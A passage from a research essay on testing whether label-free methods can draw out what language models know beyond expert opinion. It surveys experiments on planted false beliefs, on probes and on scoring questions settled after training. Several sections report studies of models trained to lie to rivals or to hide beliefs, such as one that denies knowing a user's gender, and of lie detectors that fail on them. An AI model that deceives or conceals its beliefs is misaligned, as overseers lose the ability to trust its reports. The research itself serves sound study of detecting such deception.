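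Evans also proposes training one model on text up to a given date, then training two copies of it further, one on later text and the other with more passes over the earlier text. Evans meant this to save money, but it would also provide a better control than Talkie's twin, which shares none of Talkie's training text. Because the two copies would have the same training up to the cutoff, comparing them would show what training on the later text, including the correction, had changed.

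## Tests in which researchers plant the truth or withhold it

Anyone who tests a vintage model has to guess which truths it has inferred from its old text. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by writing the training data themselves. They then know which claims the model was trained on, which of those are false, and what evidence there is against the false ones.

### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

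In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early set of 96 such models. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of two-answer questions. Each resulting model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given the name Bob learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

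The main test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A probe trained to give Bob's answers averaged 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and one trained on correct answers averaged 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained with labels recovered 75% of the gap between these two averages, and 89% when the questions did not get harder.

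Label-free methods did worse, especially when they were trained on everything.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, Alice's and Bob's |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% of the gap | 15% |
| Method based on principal components | 54% | 36% |

Mallen and colleagues say the right-hand column shows these methods used as intended. In Alice's easy questions, the truth and the model's output agree. The full mixture also contains questions on which they differ, so a search without labels can pick out the output, Bob's rule or something else. For both columns, the researchers used some correct labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

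Even the better figures are only partly relevant to knowledge no human holds, because the correct answers were in the fine-tuning data under Alice's name, and Bob's errors follow one simple rule per dataset. The experiment shows that a model trained to say something false can still represent the truth, which is necessary but not sufficient for eliciting that truth without labels.

Later work has made the results look more fragile. Mallen and colleagues had also tried to flag Bob's questions by looking for unusual internal activity, and reached an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors of this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

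*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the task calls for, because the two are always the same in those conversations. On one model that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples.

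In another model, two probes were both 100% accurate on allies, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986. The conversations with allies could not distinguish the two probes, and misconception testbeds have the same defect. However, the experiment is very simple, and the probe may only have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions Jayabahu tested lied reliably.

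A model trained to say false things may not know that they are false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

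On these models, the median accuracy of three lie detectors that don't read the reasoning was between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. On models merely told to lie, it was between 0.81 and 0.85. Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such tests, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. The French translation is a good way to reduce this problem, because it tests whether the model uses the belief in a task that includes no question about it.

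### Falsehoods planted in documents and prompts

Researchers can try to change what a model believes instead of training it to give wrong answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with synthetic document fine-tuning. One of their false claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

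The planted beliefs behaved much like ordinary ones unless they were absurd. Models used them when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually kept the beliefs even when told that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. They held claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, less firmly.

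The evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge, and it mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when the false claim was only in the prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A truth probe's result can therefore reflect what is in the prompt without showing that the model will maintain the claim.

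A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 planted falsehoods, 20 planted truths and 20 truths it already had. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model may not have disbelieved the falsehoods the probes caught. Slocum and colleagues noticed that the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and suspect that the probes relied on this.

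Sutradhar and Roger (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, 2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document, and then tested it on new claims. They measured how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

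These beliefs were weaker than those planted through documents, especially when a user twice insisted that the model was wrong. The researchers also decoded the model's middle layers into words and found no increase in words like "false" and "incorrect". They still caution that they can't tell from behavior alone whether a model believes a claim or is going along with it. They add that further training to stop the model from citing the prompt makes their own measure less trustworthy.

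If a model really has come to believe the planted claim that cakes bake at 450°F, a direct reporter of its beliefs and a simulator of the experts who wrote the documents should both say 450°F. A label-free elicitation method that returns the planted claim therefore hasn't failed. Researchers can tell the reporter from the simulator only if the training data also gives the model a reason to reject what the experts say.

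### Corpora that contain both answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined whether training alone gives a model such a reason. The main corpora contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In some corpora the errors were random. In others they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each corpus and measured

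share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible false answer)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. Summing the probabilities of the false answers matters because random errors take many forms. If ten false answers are possible, such a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.05. It therefore ranks the correct answer above each false one without preferring the truth. This flaw led Krestnikov to withdraw an earlier claim that models prefer truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe.

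When the errors were random, the largest of the original models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, and closer to 50% after Krestnikov adjusted for answer length. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, also showed no preference between the truth and a coherent false rule. When the false rule supplied 80% of the examples, a small model preferred it in about 90% of comparisons.

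There were two exceptions. In the first, the false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer had a share of 55.6% against this rule in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov could not explain why. In the second, problems included checks that linked one area of mathematics to another. A model of the same size preferred the correct answer in 60.5% of comparisons with the checks and 51.4% without them, but Krestnikov did not measure the share in this case.

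This is discouraging for questions that experts get wrong, since their errors are usually coherent and common. But in most of these corpora, only the correct solutions contradicted the false rule, so a model had no basis for favoring either rule. The linked checks begin to provide such a basis. The experiments also measure only which answer a model predicts, not whether it represents the truth in a form that a probe could find, though the co-occurrence account of truth features suggests that a probe would also tend to classify a coherent falsehood as true.

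### Truths that follow from scattered evidence

A test comes closer to the case of knowledge no human holds if the training data omits the truth but includes enough evidence to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five unnamed ones. A typical example gives the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. No document identifies City 50337, and the known cities are all at least 2,000 km from it, but the distances together are enough to identify it as Paris.

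After about 5,000 examples per city, the models named the correct city 56% of the time. They could also use the answer to choose among typical foods from neighboring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57%. The researchers asked the same questions about the other unnamed cities to check that the models weren't simply biased toward answering "Paris". The model essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples directly in the prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning. The trained models had therefore probably inferred the locations during training instead of working them out from remembered distances when asked.

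Four other tasks, with coins, arithmetic functions and logical variables, gave mixed results. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models were poor at stating the probability, but those trained on the 80% coin usually gave "0.8" more weight, which let the researchers classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. These models are several generations old, so current ones can probably draw harder inferences.

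But no document in the city experiment contained the claim that City 50337 was Tokyo. The models had no expert opinion to give in place of the truth, and the researchers just asked them for the answer. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested statements that conflicted with examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations in which an assistant always refuses to give medical advice, together with statements that it gives advice about certain body parts. The statements had a real but tiny effect, roughly equivalent to raising the probability of giving advice from 1% to 3%. A model can evidently learn one thing from statements in documents and another from the pattern of examples, without reconciling them.

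Models can also learn which sources to trust. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained on information from sources of varying reliability were 98% accurate when the reliable source was always right, and about as accurate when it was right 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to 60% when it was right half the time. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets results like this as models inferring that a source is reliable because that would explain why the rest of the training data agrees with it. Experts who are usually right should therefore acquire considerable authority in a model, as a realistic test requires.

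### An invented world with mistaken experts

No published study appears to have run a test in which experts confidently agree on a wrong answer and only scattered measurements imply the right one. Existing techniques would be enough to try it. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an invented disease, fen fever, has 500 invented remedies. Half the patients recover within a week without treatment. Of the remedies, 250 do nothing and 250 raise that recovery rate to 70%. Experts are right about 360 remedies, recommend 20 that are useless, reject 20 that work, and have no opinion on the other 100.

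The model is trained mainly on two kinds of document. Textbooks, guidelines and interviews state the experts' opinions confidently and without dissent. Each patient note records one person, one remedy and whether the fever had gone after a week. The remedies are allocated at random, and no note compares patients or gives a recovery rate. Nobody in these documents argues for the truth about the 40 disputed remedies, whereas continental drift had published supporters in 1930.

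Take brallic, a useless remedy that the experts recommend. If 100 of 200 patients who took it recovered, the odds that it is useless, judged from the notes alone, are

(0.5/0.7)¹⁰⁰ × (0.5/0.3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 million to 1

The experts are right nine times out of ten, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of brallic. Combining the two sets of odds still leaves about 4 million to 1 against it. A language model will use the evidence much less efficiently, so it would be sensible to start with about 5,000 notes per remedy, as many examples as Treutlein and colleagues used per city. That makes 2.5 million notes, but each can be just one line long.

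Researchers must then show that the model has drawn the inference. Correct predictions of new patient notes aren't enough, because a model could learn that "recovered" follows "brallic" half the time without connecting this to whether brallic works. A better check is to have the model predict a consequence that appears in neither the notes nor the experts' statements. Suppose a test paper turns blue in remedies that work and stays white in the rest. The training data includes this rule and laboratory reports for the 360 remedies that experts are right about and the 100 they have no opinion on, but no reports for the 40 disputed ones. The researchers then ask the model to complete a report on brallic. It should predict blue if it relies on the experts, and white if it has concluded from the notes that brallic is useless.

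A second copy of the model provides the comparison. Its training data is identical except that the notes on the 40 disputed remedies agree with the experts. For a useless remedy that the experts recommend, the effect of the notes is

effect = log[P(white)/P(blue)] in the first model − log[P(white)/P(blue)] in the second

and for a remedy they wrongly reject, white and blue change places. If the first model gives white a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.1, the effect is about 2.6. A positive effect alone would be too weak a standard, since Meinke and Evans found one that barely changed what their model did. The first model should also consider the correct color more likely than not. A remedy passes the control if it meets both conditions.

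Researchers can then run CCS or ICM on statements such as "Brallic shortens fen fever" and look at the disputed remedies.

| Does the remedy pass the control? | Label-free answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agrees with the patient notes | The method found a truth that every expert in the training data denies |
| Yes | Agrees with the experts | The method reported expert opinion, although the model had inferred the truth |
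| No | Agrees with the experts | The model may never have drawn the inference |
| No | Agrees with the patient notes | Chance, or a flaw in the documents |

A single remedy could land in any row by luck, so the pattern across all 40 matters. The second row also needs a probe trained on correct labels, as a vintage model does. Here the probe's training examples must include some of the disputed remedies. Otherwise it would have the same problem as Jayabahu's probe for allies and might learn expert opinion. Models can switch during training between following what is true and what sounds true, as Wen and colleagues found in pretraining, so the test should also cover several saved versions of the model.

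### What an invented world leaves out

A planted truth is probably easier to find than a natural one. Every remedy either works or doesn't, and fine-tuning on thousands of similar documents about this one property may make it unusually prominent. The documents' style may also reveal the answer, as the words for surprise may have done in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. The same program should therefore write the documents about disputed and undisputed remedies, without information about which are which.

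The experts are also too simple. Real medical opinion appears in millions of documents and is connected to chemistry, anatomy and the careers of the people who hold it. Four hundred verdicts on one disease give a model very little to simulate, so it is less likely to simulate the experts instead of reporting the truth.

Researchers could strengthen the experts by giving them a theory, such as that bitter remedies cool the blood, from which both their correct and incorrect verdicts follow. Krestnikov's results suggest that such a coherent error would compete well with the truth. Starting from a large pretrained model would also help, because it already represents how doctors talk and how guidelines are written. Even small cues might then lead the model to adopt a whole outlook. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier finding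 that a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as though it lived in the 19th century.

The hardest limit to remove is that a person already understands the planted truth. The researchers chose which remedies work, and "works" is a concept the model learned from human writing. Any statistician with access to the notes could also find the answer, so a method would pass if it simulated a diligent outsider instead of the world's own experts. Making the evidence more complicated would rule out less capable outsiders, but the researchers still have to know the rule that generated it, so they can't plant a truth that depends on a concept nobody has thought of.

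## Questions settled only after the model was trained

Researchers could also test a model on questions that are still open. They would freeze the model, record the answer a label-free method returns for each question, and mark those answers once somebody publishes a proof or finishes an experiment. Nobody knew the correct answers while the model was in training, and the expert opinion it learned about was real rather than invented.

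No published study appears to have tested a label-free method on questions settled only after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on datasets that came with answers. Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets, but the questions in them either already had answers or could never have them.

Researchers would have to record the model's verdicts, along with the prompt, the layer and the rule for choosing a reading, all fixed before the answers are known. With CCS, anyone who chose between the two readings afterwards could turn 40% accuracy into 60%. Researchers should also ask experts for their opinions beforehand, because people may misremember what they believed once they know the answer. It would help to ask the frozen model what experts think too, since a label-free method might return expert opinion instead.

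Researchers could run the test today, without waiting for more questions to be settled, by using models trained before recent answers were known. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) used two open-weight models with knowledge cutoffs in June and August 2024. Anything that people first settled in 2026 is new to both. Because the researchers would already know the answers, they would have to choose their method on other data and run the test only once.

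The choice of questions CCS learns from also matters. If the true statements are mostly old and the false ones mostly recent, a probe can separate them by date. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions from before the cutoff that the model still gets wrong, and to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords. A test on newly settled questions needs both precautions.

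### What the mathematics of 2026 supplies

Mathematics suits this design because a proof settles a question for good, and in 2026 AI systems settled a great many.

The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers needs about n² steps, or a million for 1,000-digit numbers. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough, or roughly 10,000 for numbers of that length, ignoring constant factors. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this with an algorithm in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. A December 2019 article about it was titled *Multiplication hits the speed limit*, and Harvey has since written that people widely believed no algorithm could do better. Nobody had proved this, and Scientific American still treated the fastest method as an open question in July 2026. In October OpenAI published an algorithm that needs very slightly fewer than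 n log n steps.

For a model trained before then, "no method can beat n log n" is an expert-error item, because the statement is false and most of the experts the model read about would have agreed with it.

Another such question is how the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. For more than fifty years, a leading conjecture held that it grows barely faster than n², the number of entries in each matrix. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's November proof puts the exponent at 9/4. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An OpenAI model refuted this in May, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Aaronson reports in *Enough with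 all the world-historic milestones* that another batch of AI results, in August, included a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture, which concerns algebras built from infinite groups.

The Jacobian conjecture is a less clear case because experts did not agree that it was true before a counterexample appeared. It concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first, as (x − y², y) does here. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By then the conjecture had a long history of failed proofs, and Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard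 book on it, had reported suspicions that it fails when there are many variables. A simulated expert might have given it a probability near 50%, so a correct "false" from a label-free method would be only weak evidence that the method does more than simulate experts.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year so far. Experts had expected it, so a method that reports their opinion gets it right, and the question can't distinguish that method from one that reports the truth.

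| Open question | What experts expected | Answer | Separates truth from expert opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any method multiply in fewer than about n log n steps? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the exponent of matrix multiplication 2? | Mostly yes | No, 9/4 | Yes |
| Is Erdős's unit-distance conjecture true? | Probably yes | No | Probably |
| Is the Jacobian conjecture true? | Divided | No | Weakly |
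| Does VP differ from VNP? | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on most of these questions before the answers were known, so the second column is based on published conjectures and recollection.

These refutations are good examples of expert error but poor candidates for latent knowledge. The AI system's point sets beat Erdős's bound by adding about 10⁻³⁸ to the exponent, although Will Sawin soon raised this to 0.014. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, notes that most of the new algorithms are "galactic", meaning their constant factors are so large that the algorithms don't matter at any practical size. A medical treatment's uselessness shows up in every table of trial results that a model reads, but hardly anything in ordinary text depends on whether some algorithm multiplies astronomically large numbers slightly faster, so a model would have had few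 chances to infer it.

### Conjectures by the hundred

A handful of famous problems is too few for a test, but several groups have assembled large collections. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each is written in the proof language Lean, so a computer can check a proof or disproof. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. The best model settled 44 of a random subset of 100 with a budget of $200 per conjecture.

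Little expert opinion backs these conjectures. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. A disproof shows that one person guessed wrong, not that a whole field did. The formal version can also differ from what the proposer meant. One conjecture states that a sequence matches the numbers in a published figure, but the Lean version defines the figure's numbers as that same sequence, so the proof is trivial.

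Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, one per paper. OpenAI's models produced counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the model. Many of the counterexamples depend on a missing condition. They use a case, such as a graph with a single vertex or a group with one element, that the mathematicians probably meant to exclude. The statement those mathematicians believed may well be true, so the 70 counterexamples don't show that they were wrong 70 times. A simulator of their opinion would label the printed version true, so a researcher who kept such items would count careless wording as expert error.

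Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Eight had already been solved, and five had no clear statement to prove or refute. The model's average stated probability of success on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its probabilities still ranked the problems fairly well, since a problem it settled had a higher probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

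These forecasts concern the model's own success, not whether the conjectures are true. A model can assign a high probability to a conjecture being true and a low probability to proving it. An elicitation test would have to ask about truth, but the study is a good example of how to keep the records. Khaitan and colleagues fixed the list and the probabilities on a given date, audited every entry, and reported the problems that stayed open.

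Confirming that a question really was open is more work than it sounds. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical questions, compared 200 of its entries with follow-up research, and the status of 56.5% changed. Burns's confidence check needs questions on which people have no view. *UQ* (2025) offers 500 that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but it would also be necessary to confirm that those were really open.

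### Experiments that had not been published

Experimental results are more likely than galactic algorithms to leave traces in a model's training text. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 prediction questions based on studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Models from late 2025 answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported.

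Sehwag and colleagues collected experts' answers and their ratings of how predictable each outcome was. Their data therefore record what experts believed, which a label-free method could mistake for the truth. Most of the mathematics questions have no such record. The useful items are those that experts thought predictable but got wrong, perhaps one in five of the items they thought predictable. Where experts called the outcome unpredictable, they had no firm opinion for the method to confuse with the truth.

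*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether experts and models could tell which of two research ideas would work better. Experts scored 48.9%, and ordinary frontier models of the time also did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a system fine-tuned on past results reached 64.4%. As with the author-gender task, the available human judges were nearly useless. Because the fine-tuning used known outcomes, it may have taught the model something new instead of drawing out what it already knew. If a label-free method reached 64% on the same pairs, that would be strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

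Success at predicting survey experiments can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct reporter, because the truth is about what people will say, and a good simulator of people gives the right answer. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) covers 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results, including for studies unpublished at its training cutoff, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The researchers got these predictions by having GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer the survey.

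Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether models could make discoveries that experts probably had no view on. They fine-tuned models on the November 2024 version of a materials database and asked for compounds that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The prompt gave the elements, some properties, and the crystal's geometry without the atoms' identities. Given 16 attempts per compound, one model named the exact formula for 21.3% to 27.8% of the compounds. The rate was highest when each combination of elements appeared only once in the training data. The same pattern held in a second task, where the models had to propose the exact edit to a DNA sequence that would change its activity in a required way.

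A compound that is new to a database isn't necessarily new to science, so some of these formulas may have been published earlier. The models also produced many wrong formulas along with the right ones, so a good test of a label-free method would be to have it score all 16 candidates before anyone looks up the answer. If it usually ranked the real compound first, it would have found something that expert opinion could not have supplied.

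### Scoring 500 settled questions

Suppose researchers freeze a model and 500 of their true/false questions are eventually settled. If experts were wrong on 8%, only 40 items can show whether a method does more than report expert opinion. Suppose a label-free method gets 24 of those right, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions is about

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.6 ± 0.15

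or 45% to 75%. That range includes 50%, so the result could be guesswork. To exclude 50%, a method with 60% accuracy would need about 97 expert errors, which at the same rate means some 1,200 settled questions.

The table compares the method with another alternative besides guessing, simulators of expert opinion. It assumes that the method gets 90% of the other 460 items right.

| Method | 460 items experts got right | 40 items experts got wrong | All 500 |
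|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator of experts | 460 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Simulator that departs from experts at random on 10% of items | 414 | 4 | 83.6% |
| Guessing | 230 | 20 | 50.0% |
| The label-free method | 414 | 24 | 87.6% |

The perfect simulator has the highest overall accuracy, so anyone who looked only at that would choose it. The label-free method looks better in the middle columns. It departs from expert opinion on 10% of the items where experts were right and 60% of those where they were wrong. Only about once in a hundred trillion tries would a simulator that made random mistakes on 10% of all items correctly answer 24 or more of the 40 that experts got wrong.

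That figure is too optimistic because experts are more often wrong where they are unsure, and a simulator's answers will also vary more on those questions. If it departed from expert opinion 40% of the time on such questions, it would have a nearly 1% chance of getting at least 24 of the 40 right. Researchers should therefore match each expert error with questions that experts answered correctly but with similar confidence, and compare how often the method's answers differ from the experts' in the two groups.

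The matched questions also guard against a method that simply doubts famous conjectures. Every expert error in the earlier table is a conjecture that turned out false, if we count the belief that multiplication had a speed limit as a conjecture. A method that rejected every conjecture would be right on all of them, but it would also reject VP ≠ VNP, which is a good reason to keep items that experts got right.

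The 40 items may provide fewer than 40 independent results. Khaitan and colleagues found that one argument settled three of their nine solved problems and another settled two. If the 40 expert errors came in pairs that always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent results, and the margin of error would grow from 15 to 21 percentage points.

### Which questions get settled

Settled questions are not a random sample of open ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model behind its October release and published 372 results. Of these, 78 (21%) are counterexamples, compared with 56% of the proposed resolutions in the random sample from recent papers. The share of conjectures that turn out false evidently depends heavily on who chose them and how hard anyone had already tried to disprove them.

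An invented example shows how much this could distort the score. Suppose experts are wrong about 80 of 1,000 open conjectures, and AI systems later settle 24 of those 80. A frozen model has the correct answer for 12 of the 24, because conjectures with a short refutation are both easier to settle and easier to recognize as false. It has the correct answer for only 5 of the 56 that remain open. A perfect elicitation method would score 50% on the expert errors that researchers can grade, but only 21% on all 80. The 56 they can't grade are more like the questions for which people want label-free elicitation.

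A second reason to expect an inflated score in mathematics is that AI systems now settle many of the questions. These systems may share training data and ways of reasoning with the frozen model, and the problems they can solve will tend to be easier for it too.

Researchers can reduce the bias by fixing the list of questions before anyone tries to settle them and reporting how many stay open. Better still, they can choose questions that will be answered whatever the answer is. A preregistered clinical trial, for example, produces a result whether or not the treatment works, provided its organisers publish it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, produced the answers themselves. They had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran every one, and analysed the 269 that gave usable results. The best model,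 Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. Researchers could build a label-free test the same way at modest cost, adding a panel of engineers to supply the expert opinion that Bansal and colleagues did not collect.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-5, with web search, predicting 79 benchmark results just after their release and before search engines had indexed them. The predictions correlated well with the results (r = 0.78), but the answers already existed, so even a test this prompt falls slightly short of testing knowledge no human holds. A stricter test would record the predictions before the experiments began.

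### Computing an answer and holding it

A later system may settle a question by doing work that the frozen model never did. If so, a label-free method that returned the experts' answer didn't miss any knowledge the frozen model had.

Two disproofs from the integer sequences show the difference. In one sequence, a number starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and after each step one may delete any of its zeros. The conjecture was that the smallest number reachable at each step never exceeds some fixed limit. Deleting zeros doesn't change the digit sum, and every multiple of 99…9, with k nines, has a digit sum of at least 9k. After multiplication by 99…9, the number must therefore have at least k digits, even with its zeros deleted. Since k can be as large as one likes, there is no limit. A model could plausibly find this argument while reading the conjecture.

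The other conjecture, which Sun proposed in 2013, predicts that dividing the numbers 2ᵏ − k by n gives every possible remainder before k reaches about twice the nth prime. It fails for n = 550,172, where the remainder 63,945 doesn't appear until k is at least 17,135,927, and nobody would expect a model to contain that fact.

A model could still have had reason for doubt. If the remainders behaved like random draws, the expected number still missing at the conjectured limit would be about

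e² / (n (ln n)²)

Summing this over every n above 100,000 gives about 0.6, so someone who had checked the conjecture only that far should have put the chance of a counterexample at nearly even. A method that returned 0.5 for this conjecture would have done better than one that trusted its proposer and confidently answered "true". Marking answers only as right or wrong would miss this difference, so researchers should score the probabilities themselves, for example by their squared distance from the truth.

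More reasoning can also improve a prediction without any new evidence. When Bansal and colleagues raised Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, the variance its predictions shared with the results rose from 35% to 49%. Most of its skill was available with little reasoning. But the lowest setting may still allow some reasoning, so 35% is an upper estimate of what the model could report immediately. A probe that reads activations at the end of a bare statement would have access to less than the model could work out in writing, as the experiment with an ant on a grid showed.

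Researchers can find out what a frozen model holds by sampling its answers many times. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a fact as latent if the right answer ever appears under very random sampling. The facts were code numbers for terms that describe what genes do. Of 378 terms that the model initially got wrong and never saw in fine-tuning, 40 passed this test, and the model was far more likely to answer those correctly after training on other terms. The test fails for true/false questions, since enough samples will contain both answers. Researchers could instead ask for a key step, such as the fact about digit sums, and keep only the questions for which the frozen model sometimes produces one.

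This screening has a drawback in mathematics. If the model can write out a proof, a computer can check it in Lean, so nobody needs label-free elicitation to learn the answer. The method would be useful for conjectures on which a model has a well-founded hunch but no proof, and those are the hardest to identify in advance. Experimental questions are easier to use, because a model that has learned from thousands of related results may predict a new one correctly without any argument that a person could check.
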